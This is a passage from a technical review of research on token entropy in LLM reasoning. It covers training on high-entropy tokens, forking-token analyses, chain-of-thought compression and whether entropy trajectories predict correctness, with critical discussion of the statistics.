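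| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% | 4,022 → 5,508 |

For the 32B model, the mask raised accuracy by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. The gains were 5.21 and 4.79 points for the 14B model, and only 1.25 and 0.83 for the 8B model. On the other four benchmarks, the 32B model gained between 0.1 and 2.9 points. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so even the largest gain is about three more problems solved. Averaging over 16 responses removes much of the random variation from sampling answers, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

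The 8B model did about equally well when trained on the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. The larger models did slightly worse with the top 10% than with the top 20%, and clearly worse with all the tokens. The 8B model did much worse when trained on only the bottom 80%, although this gave it four times as many tokens to learn from as the top 20%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask helps the model explore. Overall entropy stayed highest with the top 20% and fell furthest with the bottom 80%, so training on the uncertain tokens kept the sampled traces more varied. They think the 8B model gained little because it lacked the capacity to benefit from more exploration. Longer reasoning may also explain some of the gains, since the mask lengthened responses for all three models. Longer responses alone can't account for the gains, because the 8B model's responses became 37% longer with almost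 no gain in accuracy.

The advantage carried over to programming, at least for the 32B model. After training on mathematics with only the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens, that model did better on LiveCodeBench than after training on all of them.

### What training changed

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training changed which positions were uncertain. They took responses from the fully trained 14B model and used earlier versions of the model to compute the entropy at every position. The base model and the final model shared 86.67% of their highest-entropy 20% of positions. Two unrelated selections would share about 20%, so training mostly kept the base model's pattern. Entropy changed mainly where it was already high and stayed low at confident positions.

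The model can make different choices at those positions despite the overlap. If it shifts from favoring one word 60/40 to favoring the other 60/40, the entropy stays the same.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's next-token distributions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative GRPO recipe. The distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and at more than 98% after SimpleRL.

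They then had the base model write solutions, but let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' token distributions differed by more than a set amount. On AIME 2024, replacing 7.8% of the tokens with DAPO's choices raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, about the level of the DAPO model. Replacing 3.9% with SimpleRL's choices raised it to over 25%, which also matched the trained model. Replacing 10.1% of the DAPO model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

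This is stronger evidence than the training experiment that a small minority of token choices accounts for the gains from reinforcement learning. But those tokens aren't always the high-entropy ones. SimpleRL mostly changed tokens at positions where the base model had been uncertain, whereas DAPO also changed many where the base model had been confident. In a comparison of two DAPO runs on a smaller model, the looser upper limit on probability increases (1.28 instead of 1.2), which Wang and colleagues also used, led to more changes at confident positions.

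### Why so few tokens can be enough

A fifth of the tokens can supply far more than a fifth of the training signal. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, work this out from the GRPO update. Ignoring clipping, if the model samples a token with probability $p$, the update pushes that token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, by an amount proportional to

$$\hat A\,(1-p).$$

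A token that was already almost certain therefore contributes almost no gradient. The average of $1-p$ over the tokens the model might sample is $1-\sum_j p(j)^2$, which is 0.48 for the 60/40 choice and 0.002 for the 0.999/0.001 one, a ratio of about 240. Masking the confident tokens removes most of the text but much less of the gradient, so it is less surprising that the model can learn without them.

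He and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a token can reveal about the reward. If $o$ is the next token, $r$ the reward and $s$ the text so far, then

$$I(o;r\mid s)\le H.$$

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the reward. It can't exceed the token's entropy, because learning a token that was already almost certain provides little information about the reward. But the entropy is only an upper limit, since a choice between two equally likely synonyms may provide no information about the reward.

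Masking therefore tests which tokens provide a useful learning signal, not which tokens determine the answer. Suppose a model confidently writes a plus sign where it needs a minus. That token determines the answer, but the model almost never samples the minus sign, so training can rarely reward it. Leaving the token out of the update would therefore have little effect on training.

Training can still change the model's predictions for the confident tokens that the mask excludes, because all positions use the same network weights. For example, an update based on "wait" or "suppose" can also change its predictions for digits and symbols.

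### Replications on smaller models

Wang and colleagues are cautious about models outside the Qwen family. When they applied DAPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B, it solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so they first had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Training on the most uncertain 20% of tokens then beat training on all tokens again, but Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing because both versions scored so low on AIME 2024. They also note that 20% may not be the best share in other settings.

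Three later papers repeated the comparison, all on Qwen2.5 models. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) tested on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng et al., 2026) averaged results over AIME and AMC, another American competition. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) used six mathematics benchmarks.

| Test | Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens only |
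|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 7B | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Lv and colleagues | 1.5B | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Lv and colleagues | 3B | 18.5% | 17.9% |
| Lv and colleagues | 7B | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Math-1.5B | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Math-7B | 45.9% | 46.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | 40.9% | 41.8% |

The high-entropy tokens did better in five of the seven comparisons, but never by more than 1.4 points. This agrees with the original result for Qwen3-8B, where the mask made little difference. None of the three papers used a text model with more than 7 billion parameters, so they don't test the larger gains at 14B and 32B. Lv and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and their models wrote about 1,100 on average, which left less room for exploration.

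Jin and colleagues trained each version three times. Scores ranged from 19.4% to 20.6% when they trained on all tokens and from 20.0% to 22.5% when they trained on the 20% with the highest entropy, so the ranges overlap. A version trained on a random 20% of tokens scored only 16.4%. This is the most useful comparison in the replications because it shows that training on high-entropy tokens worked better than training on the same number of randomly chosen ones.

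The random version may have scored low for some other reason, though. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) shows that dropping tokens at random and scaling up the rest leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only makes it noisier. Keeping a random 80% of tokens should therefore work nearly as well as keeping them all, but in the tests by Jin and colleagues it scored 17.4%, 2.6 points lower.

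### Do confident tokens teach the model anything?

He and colleagues tested the confident tokens directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of four groups of tokens at a time, divided by whether the trace was right or wrong and whether the token's entropy was above or below average. Low-entropy tokens helped early in training, but the gains soon levelled off. On right traces, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024. It also made the model's answers less varied. On wrong traces, training on high-entropy tokens was about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy ones.

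Chen and colleagues find that training on some of the confident tokens also helps. Their method, LESS, identifies runs of at least a few low-entropy tokens and checks whether they appear in correct traces, incorrect traces or both. Runs found in both get no update, while runs found in only one kind get an update in proportion to how many traces of that kind contain them. High-entropy tokens keep their usual updates. LESS beat training on all tokens by 3.3, 1.8 and 2.0 points on the three models, and training on high-entropy tokens alone by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

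This result conflicts less with the work of Wang and colleagues than it appears to. LESS never gives low-entropy tokens larger updates than GRPO would, and it gives most of them smaller updates or none. It works like a more selective mask, keeping the confident passages that distinguish right traces from wrong ones. The gain over the high-entropy mask suggests that those passages carry some useful signal.

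Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy on a benchmark and how much its correct solutions share low-entropy passages. Problem difficulty could explain this, since correct solutions to easy problems are probably more alike.

Confident tokens are more clearly useful in questions about images. Jin and colleagues found that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave an average score of 56.2% on five visual benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for all tokens and 56.0% for a random 20%. To find out why, they added noise to the image and measured how much the distribution for each token changed. The top 20% by entropy included only 59% of the tokens that depended most on the image. A clear image often makes the model more certain of the next word, so selecting tokens by entropy leaves out many that describe the image.

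Choosing tokens by both entropy and dependence on the image raised the average over seven benchmarks to 58.8%, compared with 57.1% when using all tokens and 56.5% when choosing by entropy alone.

Entropy masks have also had mixed results in other kinds of training. *TIP* (2026) tested them in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes text and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to it. When the student trained on only the half of the tokens it was most uncertain about, it matched or beat training on all of them on most benchmarks, and a Llama model's accuracy on MATH rose from 71.0% to 74.0%. Training on less than half often did worse than training on all the tokens, which suggests that some of the tokens the student was confident about were useful.

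The mask lowered accuracy in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example solutions. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the same threshold of 0.672, and accuracy fell from 27.0% to 24.2% on AIME 2024 and from 28.8% to 25.1% on AIME 2025. One possible reason is that example solutions contain facts and steps the model must learn to reproduce exactly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on text it wrote itself.

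### Is entropy the right way to choose the minority?

Entropy ignores which token the model picked, so Lv and colleagues combine it with log-probability in what they call the Relative Surprisal Index:

$$\text{RSI} = 1+\frac{\log p}{H},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the sampled token. The index is 0 when the token is exactly as surprising as the average for that position, positive when it is less surprising and negative when it is more so. In the 60/40 example, it is 0.24 for the likelier token and −0.36 for the other. In the 0.999/0.001 example, it is 0.87 for the likely token and about −870 for the unlikely one.

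Lv and colleagues trained only on tokens with an index between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, which excludes the most predictable tokens and rare slips at confident positions. Training on the remaining tokens beat training on all tokens by 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points on the three models. On the 3B model, removing the lower limit eliminated the gain, and removing the upper one reduced it to 0.6 points. However, each model's upper limit was the best of the three values tested. With an upper limit of 0.8 for all three models, the gains were 0.4, 0.9 and 2.2 points.

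*Beyond Entropy* (2026) picks tokens by how much their distributions differ from the average for the group of traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 66.2% on GSM8K when trained on the top 10% of tokens, compared with 57.5% when trained on all of them. But training on the other 90% also beat training on all tokens, with a score of 60.6%. Meng and colleagues found something similar when they gave some tokens larger updates than others. Favoring the tokens whose distributions were changing most raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 45.1%, and favoring those changing least raised it to 44.9%. If opposite choices both help, a gain from favoring one group of tokens is weak evidence that those tokens are special.

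*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing whole traces for training. It scores each trace by adding up the entropy of its most uncertain 0.5% of tokens. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the highest-scoring fifth of a mathematics dataset gave an average accuracy of 31.3%, compared with 31.8% for the full dataset, 23.9% for a random fifth and 11.8% for the lowest-scoring fifth.

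Length accounts for much of this, because the score is a sum and 0.5% of a long trace is more tokens than 0.5% of a short one. Choosing the longest traces gave 29.1%, which achieved about two-thirds of the score's improvement over a random choice. Li and colleagues also found that the average entropy of the uncertain tokens did not separate good traces from bad ones, so the useful signal seems to be the number of uncertain tokens in a trace rather than how uncertain the model is at each.

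## Does high entropy at a token mean that a decision is made there?

Entropy can be high at a token even when every likely choice leads to the same answer, so high entropy does not by itself show that a decision is made there. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the sign of a decision when they call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the same, defining "decision points" as all positions where entropy exceeds a set value.

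*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) had already used "forking token" in a stricter sense. A token is a fork if replacing it with another probable token greatly changes the outcome, which on a reasoning problem is the distribution of final answers. This definition doesn't depend on entropy, so a token can have high entropy without being a fork, or be a fork despite having low entropy.

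Suppose a model is solving an equation. It begins a sentence with "so" or "thus", each with a probability of 0.5. It then moves a term across the equals sign, writing the correct plus sign with a probability of 0.95 and a minus sign with 0.05. It reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a plus sign and never after a minus sign.

| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy | Chance of a right answer |
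|---|---|---|---|
| "so" or "thus" | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 76% after either word |
| plus or minus | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% after plus, 0% after minus |

The first position is above the threshold of 0.672 nats that Wang and colleagues used, but the choice there doesn't affect the answer. The second is far below the threshold, yet a minus sign there makes the solution wrong. The risk at one such sign is small, but in a solution with ten of them, the model would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

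### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues look for forks by trying out the alternatives. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has five steps:

1. The model answers a question once, always choosing the most likely token. This answer is the base path.
2. At each position, the software finds the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
3. It places each of these tokens after the preceding text and has the model write 30 completions.
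4. A second language model extracts the final answer from each completion.
5. Statistical tests look for positions where the distribution of answers changes suddenly.

If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after the model writes token $w$ at position $t$, the overall distribution at that position is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}.$$

The first test measures how far $o_t$ has moved from its starting point at each position along the base path, then checks whether a curve with at least one sudden break fits these distances much better than one without. The second test looks at the tokens the model didn't choose. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of those that would move the answer distribution by more than a threshold distance. From these sums it calculates the chance of generating the whole answer without sampling any such token, which Bigelow and colleagues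 call the survival rate. With only two possible answers, their main threshold of 0.6 corresponds to moving about 42 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other.

They applied both tests to GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
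| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | 27% | 0.18 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 7% | 0.27 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |

On CoinFlip, no answer had a sudden change, but the survival rate was only 0.20. The base path can be stable even when less likely tokens would have led to a different outcome. In most cases the risk built up slowly over many positions, as with the ten signs, although a few tokens carried a large risk by themselves.

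Some of the forks were obvious decisions. One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in 1967. Almost all the probability then moved to Mia Sara. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then gave the result as 9.8. For the first digit of that result, 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. These two digits alone contribute 0.69 nats of entropy, so this fork would also have passed the threshold of Wang and colleagues.

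Other forks occurred at tokens where a reader would have little reason to suspect a decision. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by", neither of which states a fact or a step of the calculation.

One limitation is that the analysis doesn't test tokens with a probability below 5%. The sign error in the example would only just meet this cut-off, and the analysis would miss a sign error with a probability of 4%.

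### Separating forks from sampling noise

Forking Paths Analysis takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens for each base path, and its estimates are noisy. If an answer's true share is 50%, an estimate from 30 completions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a jump between neighboring positions may be due to chance.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how much of the variation is noise. They ran the analysis on 100 MMLU questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, resampling at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They generated 200 completions for each alternative. As the number of completions $S$ grew, the differences between repeated estimates shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, as expected if they came from sampling alone. The curves became smooth, apart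 from sharp changes at a few positions.

The 2024 paper described the model's uncertainty as surprisingly chaotic, but much of that was probably noise. The smooth curves also suggest that most high-entropy tokens are not sharp forks, since an answer has only a few such forks, while a 200-token answer has 40 tokens in its top fifth by entropy. Many tokens could still have a small effect each, because the curves can drift slowly between forks.

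The smoothness also reduces the compute the analysis needs. If the answer distribution barely changes over 20 tokens, completions from all 20 positions help estimate the same distribution. The new method first uses a change-point algorithm to divide the base path into segments. Within each segment, it combines the answer counts from nearby positions, giving the closest ones the most weight. Its settings are the ones that best predict held-out completions.

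According to *Forking Fast*, this makes sampling about 15 times as efficient within segments and about 4 times as efficient without losing accuracy in locating forks. However, smoothing helps least near larger shifts, where it would be most useful. It helped near forks when the threshold for a fork was a shift of 10 percentage points between neighboring positions, but it gave no clear benefit at 15 points and was slightly worse than the raw data at 20. Resampling at wider intervals also saves tokens, but the method effectively missed the forks at intervals of 16 tokens or more. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions and fairly short completions.

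### Planning phrases and connecting words

Resampling takes too much compute for most training runs, so some researchers classify uncertain tokens by their wording. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* looks for tokens used to plan the solution. It collects phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, groups phrases with similar meanings and keeps the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions. A token counts as a planning token if it is part of one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach".

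Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others occurred where the phrasing or calculation could vary without changing the overall plan.

Planning tokens make up less than 10% of the high-entropy group partly because planning phrases are rare. If the same cut-off applies (the top 30% of tokens by entropy), high-entropy planning tokens make up less than 3% of the text. More than half of all planning tokens have high entropy, so planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text in total. Even if all of them had high entropy, they would make up less than a fifth of the high-entropy group.

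Planning tokens also differ from forks. A model can write "let's consider the case" and reach the answer it would have reached anyway, while a wrong sign made in carrying out a plan can change the answer. The result shows that high entropy is a poor indicator of planning, but it doesn't show how many high-entropy tokens affect the answer.

Methods that use uncertainty to find important tokens differ in which tokens they select. *ARES* (2025) counts a high-entropy token only if it is on a list of words that a GPT model classified as relevant to reasoning, and the list leaves out digits and single letters. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose where to start new branches, and it branches most often at variables, digits and operators. The ARES filter would remove many of these tokens, although 83% of the branching points on AIME 2024 came in the middle of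 a key reasoning step or right after one.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate wording from content within the entropy itself. If $s$ is the probability that the next token is a connecting word or formatting, then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_S + (1-s)\,H_C.$$

Here $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether such a token comes next, $H_S$ is the uncertainty about which one, and $H_C$ is the uncertainty about the content if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a connecting word, "so" and "thus" are equally likely, and the only possible content token is "12". The entropy is then 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 nats, even though there is no uncertainty about the content.

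In small Qwen2.5 models with extra mathematical training or distillation from DeepSeek-R1, connecting words and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of tokens. In the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, they made up at most 3%.

Connecting words such as "wait" and "so" evidently lead to different continuations. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the choice of connecting word carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token, more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin toss. But this measure covers only the first content token, and the different continuations could still reach the same answer.

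### Testing only the uncertain tokens

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) combine the two definitions. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two numbers in a financial document refer to the same fact. In one response, entropy was high at a position where the choice was between "company" and "company's", which mean nearly the same thing, so they wanted a test that would exclude such positions.

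The method selects the five positions with the highest entropy in a response. At each position, it substitutes each of the three most likely alternative tokens and generates ten continuations per substitute. The position counts as a fork if, for at least one substitute, more than half the continuations end in a different answer from the original. This takes 150 continuations per response, far fewer than resampling at every token would require.

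The forks differed between training methods. After training on worked solutions and then RLVR, many forks were task-related words, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". After RLVR alone, more of them were general words such as "but", "if" and "because". So the same kind of connecting word can be a real fork in one model and matter much less in another.

The method tests only the five positions with the highest entropy, so it can miss decisions made where entropy is low. For example, it would usually exclude a position where a sign error has a 5% probability. It also compares each continuation with the original answer instead of with fresh continuations of the original token. If the model would reach another answer 60% of the time even with the original token, a harmless substitution could pass the test.

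### Does a shortened trace need its uncertain parts?

If entropy marks the important parts of a trace, shortening the trace to those parts should preserve more accuracy than keeping random ones. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio et al., 2026) found that earlier papers disagreed about which parts to keep. Some recommended deleting low-entropy text as redundant, and others recommended keeping it. The papers also disagreed on whether high entropy marked real forks or a model that was struggling. Most had tested only mathematics, and few had compared their method with random deletion.

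Candussio and colleagues made that comparison on six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. They kept a share of the sentences in each trace and had the model answer immediately from what was left. On AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, keeping the highest-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones for all six models, though some differences were tiny. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences was no better overall.

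Selecting single tokens seemed to work better. In mathematics, keeping low-entropy tokens usually beat keeping random ones, but this advantage depended on numbers, which tend to have low entropy. Candussio and colleagues showed this by copying the model's original internal activations into the tokens they kept, so each token retained information from the full trace. The table shows how much of a trace the six models then needed, on average, to keep 90% of their original accuracy on AIME 2025.

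| Tokens kept first | Share of the trace needed |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 22% |
| Random | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 78% |

This is strong evidence that high-entropy tokens don't hold the content of a solution. It is weaker evidence that decisions aren't made there, because later text records the result of a decision. For example, after choosing 9.8 over 8.9, the model may repeat 9.8 several times with near certainty, so deleting the token where it made the choice removes very little information.

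Copying is a more general problem for these tests. Papamichalis and Ruane found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 75.5% of GSM8K problems correctly when it could reread all of its trace except the boxed answer. When they also deleted the final sentence and all remaining mentions of the correct answer, accuracy fell to 41.2%. Some of the deleted text was real reasoning, but much of the original score probably came from copying the answer.

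### Entropy as a first screen

Entropy can still be useful for finding forks even if most high-entropy tokens aren't forks. The best case for this comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*. They define a position's forking value as the variance in the chance of success over the tokens the model might choose:

$$\nu = \text{Var}_{w\sim p}\,Q(w) = C\kappa, \qquad C = 1-\sum_j p(j)^2.$$

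$Q(w)$ is the chance of a right answer after token $w$, and $C$ is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The consequence $\kappa$ is half the average squared difference in $Q$ between two draws that differ. Forking value is narrower than Bigelow and colleagues' definition because it does not count a switch from one wrong answer to another.

For "so" and "thus", $C$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is zero, so the forking value is zero. For the two signs, $C$ is 0.095 and $\kappa$ is 0.32, so the forking value is 0.03. If the model were equally likely to write either sign, with the same consequences, the forking value would be 0.16, about five times as high.

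The consequence can't exceed 0.5 and $C$ can't exceed the entropy, so a position's forking value is at most half its entropy. Entropy similarly limits how much information a token can give about the reward. A position with low entropy can still be an important fork, though, because the forking values along a trace add up, on average, to only $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the chance of success at the start. In the example $V$ is 0.76, so the total is 0.18, and the sign accounts for a sixth of it.

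To measure forking value, Zhao and colleagues generated 3.58 million continuations from positions in 800 responses by Qwen3-8B-Base. The top 20% of tokens by entropy within each response accounted for 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones. An earlier measurement with fewer branches gave 68% for correct responses and 63% for wrong ones. For this model, examining the most uncertain fifth of positions would therefore capture more than half of what affects success, and those positions can be found using probabilities the model has already computed.

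This is mostly because the model switches between tokens more often at those positions, not because each switch matters more. The average consequence of a switch was roughly constant across most of the entropy ranking. The main exception was the top 0.25% of tokens, or about two per response, where the average consequence was about six times as high as at moderately uncertain positions.

High-entropy tokens typically had a small effect. In correct responses, the 2.5% of positions with the highest entropy had an average forking value of 0.0039, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in the chance of success. For the next 2.5%, the standard deviation was about 3 points. The true effects may be smaller, since the estimated forking values added up to more than twice the theoretical total. Because these are averages, a few tokens could also have large effects while many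 have none.

Zhao and colleagues then used the entropy ranking in training, giving the largest updates to the most uncertain tokens in each response. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 33.8%, compared with 25.5% when they ranked the tokens at random and 17.6% when they reversed the ranking. They trained each version only once, and the benchmark is small, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the ranking contains useful information.

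An imperfect screen can still work for training, because a fork it misses in one response may rank higher in another. Finding the mistake in a particular trace is harder, because about a third of the forking value in the correct responses was outside the top fifth of tokens by entropy. The sign error in the example would probably be outside it too.

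## Does it matter when in a trace the model becomes certain?

More confident traces are somewhat more often right, yet a minority of uncertain tokens provides much of what a model learns in training. These two findings would fit together if good reasoning is uncertain while the model explores and certain by the time it concludes. An average over the trace can't show this, because it ignores the order of the values. Here are four imaginary traces with four steps each:

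| Course of entropy | Entropy at each step | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Early commitment | 1.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Late commitment | 1.2, 1.5, 1.4, 0.3 | 1.10 |
| Back and forth | 1.2, 0.3, 1.2, 0.3 | 0.75 |

The first and last traces have the same average entropy, but their entropy changes very differently from start to finish. The third trace explores longest before it reaches a conclusion, and a method that favors low average entropy would rank it last.

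*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats token-by-token uncertainty as a time series and reports that its profile strongly predicts correctness in mathematics and logic. However, some features of the profile predict less well than the average. In *REWIND* (2026), the highest entropy at any one token predicted wrong answers on MATH500 with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.746 for mean token entropy.

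### Does a steady fall predict a right answer?

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured uncertainty about the final answer instead of the next token. A model can be unsure whether to write "so" or "thus" next and still be certain of its answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) formalizes this using the probability of each final answer given the reasoning so far, taken over all the ways the trace might continue.

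Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated one trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, Zhao had the model complete the solution five times and computed the entropy of the five answers. Five matching answers give an entropy of zero, and a 4–1 split gives 0.50 nats. A trace counted as steady if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats between steps.

| Trace | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
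| Entropy never rose | 152 | 69 | 68.8% |
| Entropy rose at least once | 37 | 42 | 46.8% |

Steadiness is a weak predictor of correctness, despite the gap of 22 percentage points. It occurred in 80% of the right traces and 62% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.59. After controlling for the number of steps, its correlation with correctness was 0.18, so it explains about 3% of the variation.

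Even the gap may be too large. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three other random seeds, the gaps were 5, 8 and 14 points. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the gap was 11.5 points and overall accuracy was about 90%, compared with 63% in the first run. Both runs used the same model, and the first used a random sample of the same problems, so chance can't explain the difference in accuracy. Something in the setup probably changed.

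The link looked stronger on MATH500. Accuracy was 63.7% for traces whose entropy never rose, 43.4% for those with one rise, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.72, but they don't account for trace length or problem difficulty. Harder problems tend to need more steps, which give entropy more chances to rise.

The study had only one trace per problem, so it can't show whether steadiness separates right from wrong traces for the same problem. Zhao adjusted for difficulty in the first run, using agreement among three extra traces, and steadiness still predicted correctness. But agreement predicted correctness better and used fewer tokens. Selecting the 221 most promising problems by agreement gave 70.6% accuracy and used about 830 tokens per problem, while selecting by steadiness gave 68.8% and used about 1,500.

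Steadiness may also partly reflect how uncertain the model is overall. Suppose a model would give the same answer 90% of the time after every step. Five completions would all agree only 59% of the time, so the measured entropy would often rise from one step to the next even though nothing had changed. A model that was almost certain throughout would show fewer of these false rises.

The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness. It averaged 0.59 nats in correct traces and 0.68 in incorrect ones. This may be because entropy starts low on easy problems and so has less room to fall.

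Zhao also reports that the calibration error of token probabilities grew along the trace, from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The confidence score was between 0.80 and 0.82 for every problem at the first step and stayed nearly constant after that. At most 42 traces had eight steps, and these longer traces were correct less often, which is enough to raise the error. The increase therefore doesn't show that the model becomes overconfident as it reasons.

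### Which part of the trace carries the signal?

Token probabilities seem to be more informative near the end of a trace. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* measured the correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy before training, using different groups of tokens on three datasets. The correlation was much higher for the last part of the response than for the first. It was low for the final answer tokens alone, which contradicts a statement in the paper's introduction that these tokens have the strongest correlation. The low correlation fits the earlier evidence that the answer token has a probability near 1 whether it is right or wrong.

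Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the signal with a small neural network called NeuralConf. Its only input is the token confidence at each position, without the question or any of the text. It maps each sequence to a point in an abstract space, where right and wrong traces form partly separate clusters (the "geometry" in the title).

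A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces, answering each question 128 times. For GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, Liu and colleagues trained NeuralConf on 600 questions and tested it on 300 others. Windows of 64 tokens generally separated right from wrong traces better the closer they were to the end. The last part of a trace also generally did better than an equally long part from the beginning, so the advantage doesn't come from seeing more tokens.

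However, the signal extended beyond the last few words. NeuralConf improved as it was given more of the ending, up to the maximum of 2,048 tokens. It also beat tail confidence, the plain average that DeepConf uses, at every length tested.

Using NeuralConf to weight votes improved the final answers only slightly:

| Voting method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
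| Top 90% by tail confidence | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

With 300 test questions, the gains over a majority vote amount to about two, one and two questions. On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading, NeuralConf was only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though it did much better with a 7-billion-parameter one. NeuralConf also needs correct answers for training, so its results show that confidence sequences contain information about correctness, but not that a method could use this information without labels.

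*From Stories to Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in the internal activations of Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond and MATH500. Two features related to uncertainty started at similar levels in right and wrong traces. Near the end, they shifted sharply towards confidence in the right traces but still indicated uncertainty in the wrong ones.

These studies partly support the idea that good reasoning explores first and then commits. Correct traces tend to end with more certainty than wrong ones, but there is no evidence that they begin with more doubt. In *From Stories to Features*, correct traces were less uncertain from soon after the start. A confident ending isn't always a good sign, since Lee and colleagues found that wrong traces on hard problems shifted more towards drawing conclusions near the end.

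### Entropy drops in right traces

*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that token entropy drops more often and further in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Its main evidence is a plot of smoothed entropy over the course of traces on AIME 2024, where entropy falls more sharply in correct traces. In an example from a single problem, the incorrect trace stays uncertain throughout.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the plot combines traces from different problems, and the correct traces come disproportionately from easier ones. The plot also shows the running average of entropy, which can fall without any increase in the number of drops between neighboring tokens. Jiang and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the drops, so we don't know how well they predict correctness.

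### Why adding up the drops isn't enough

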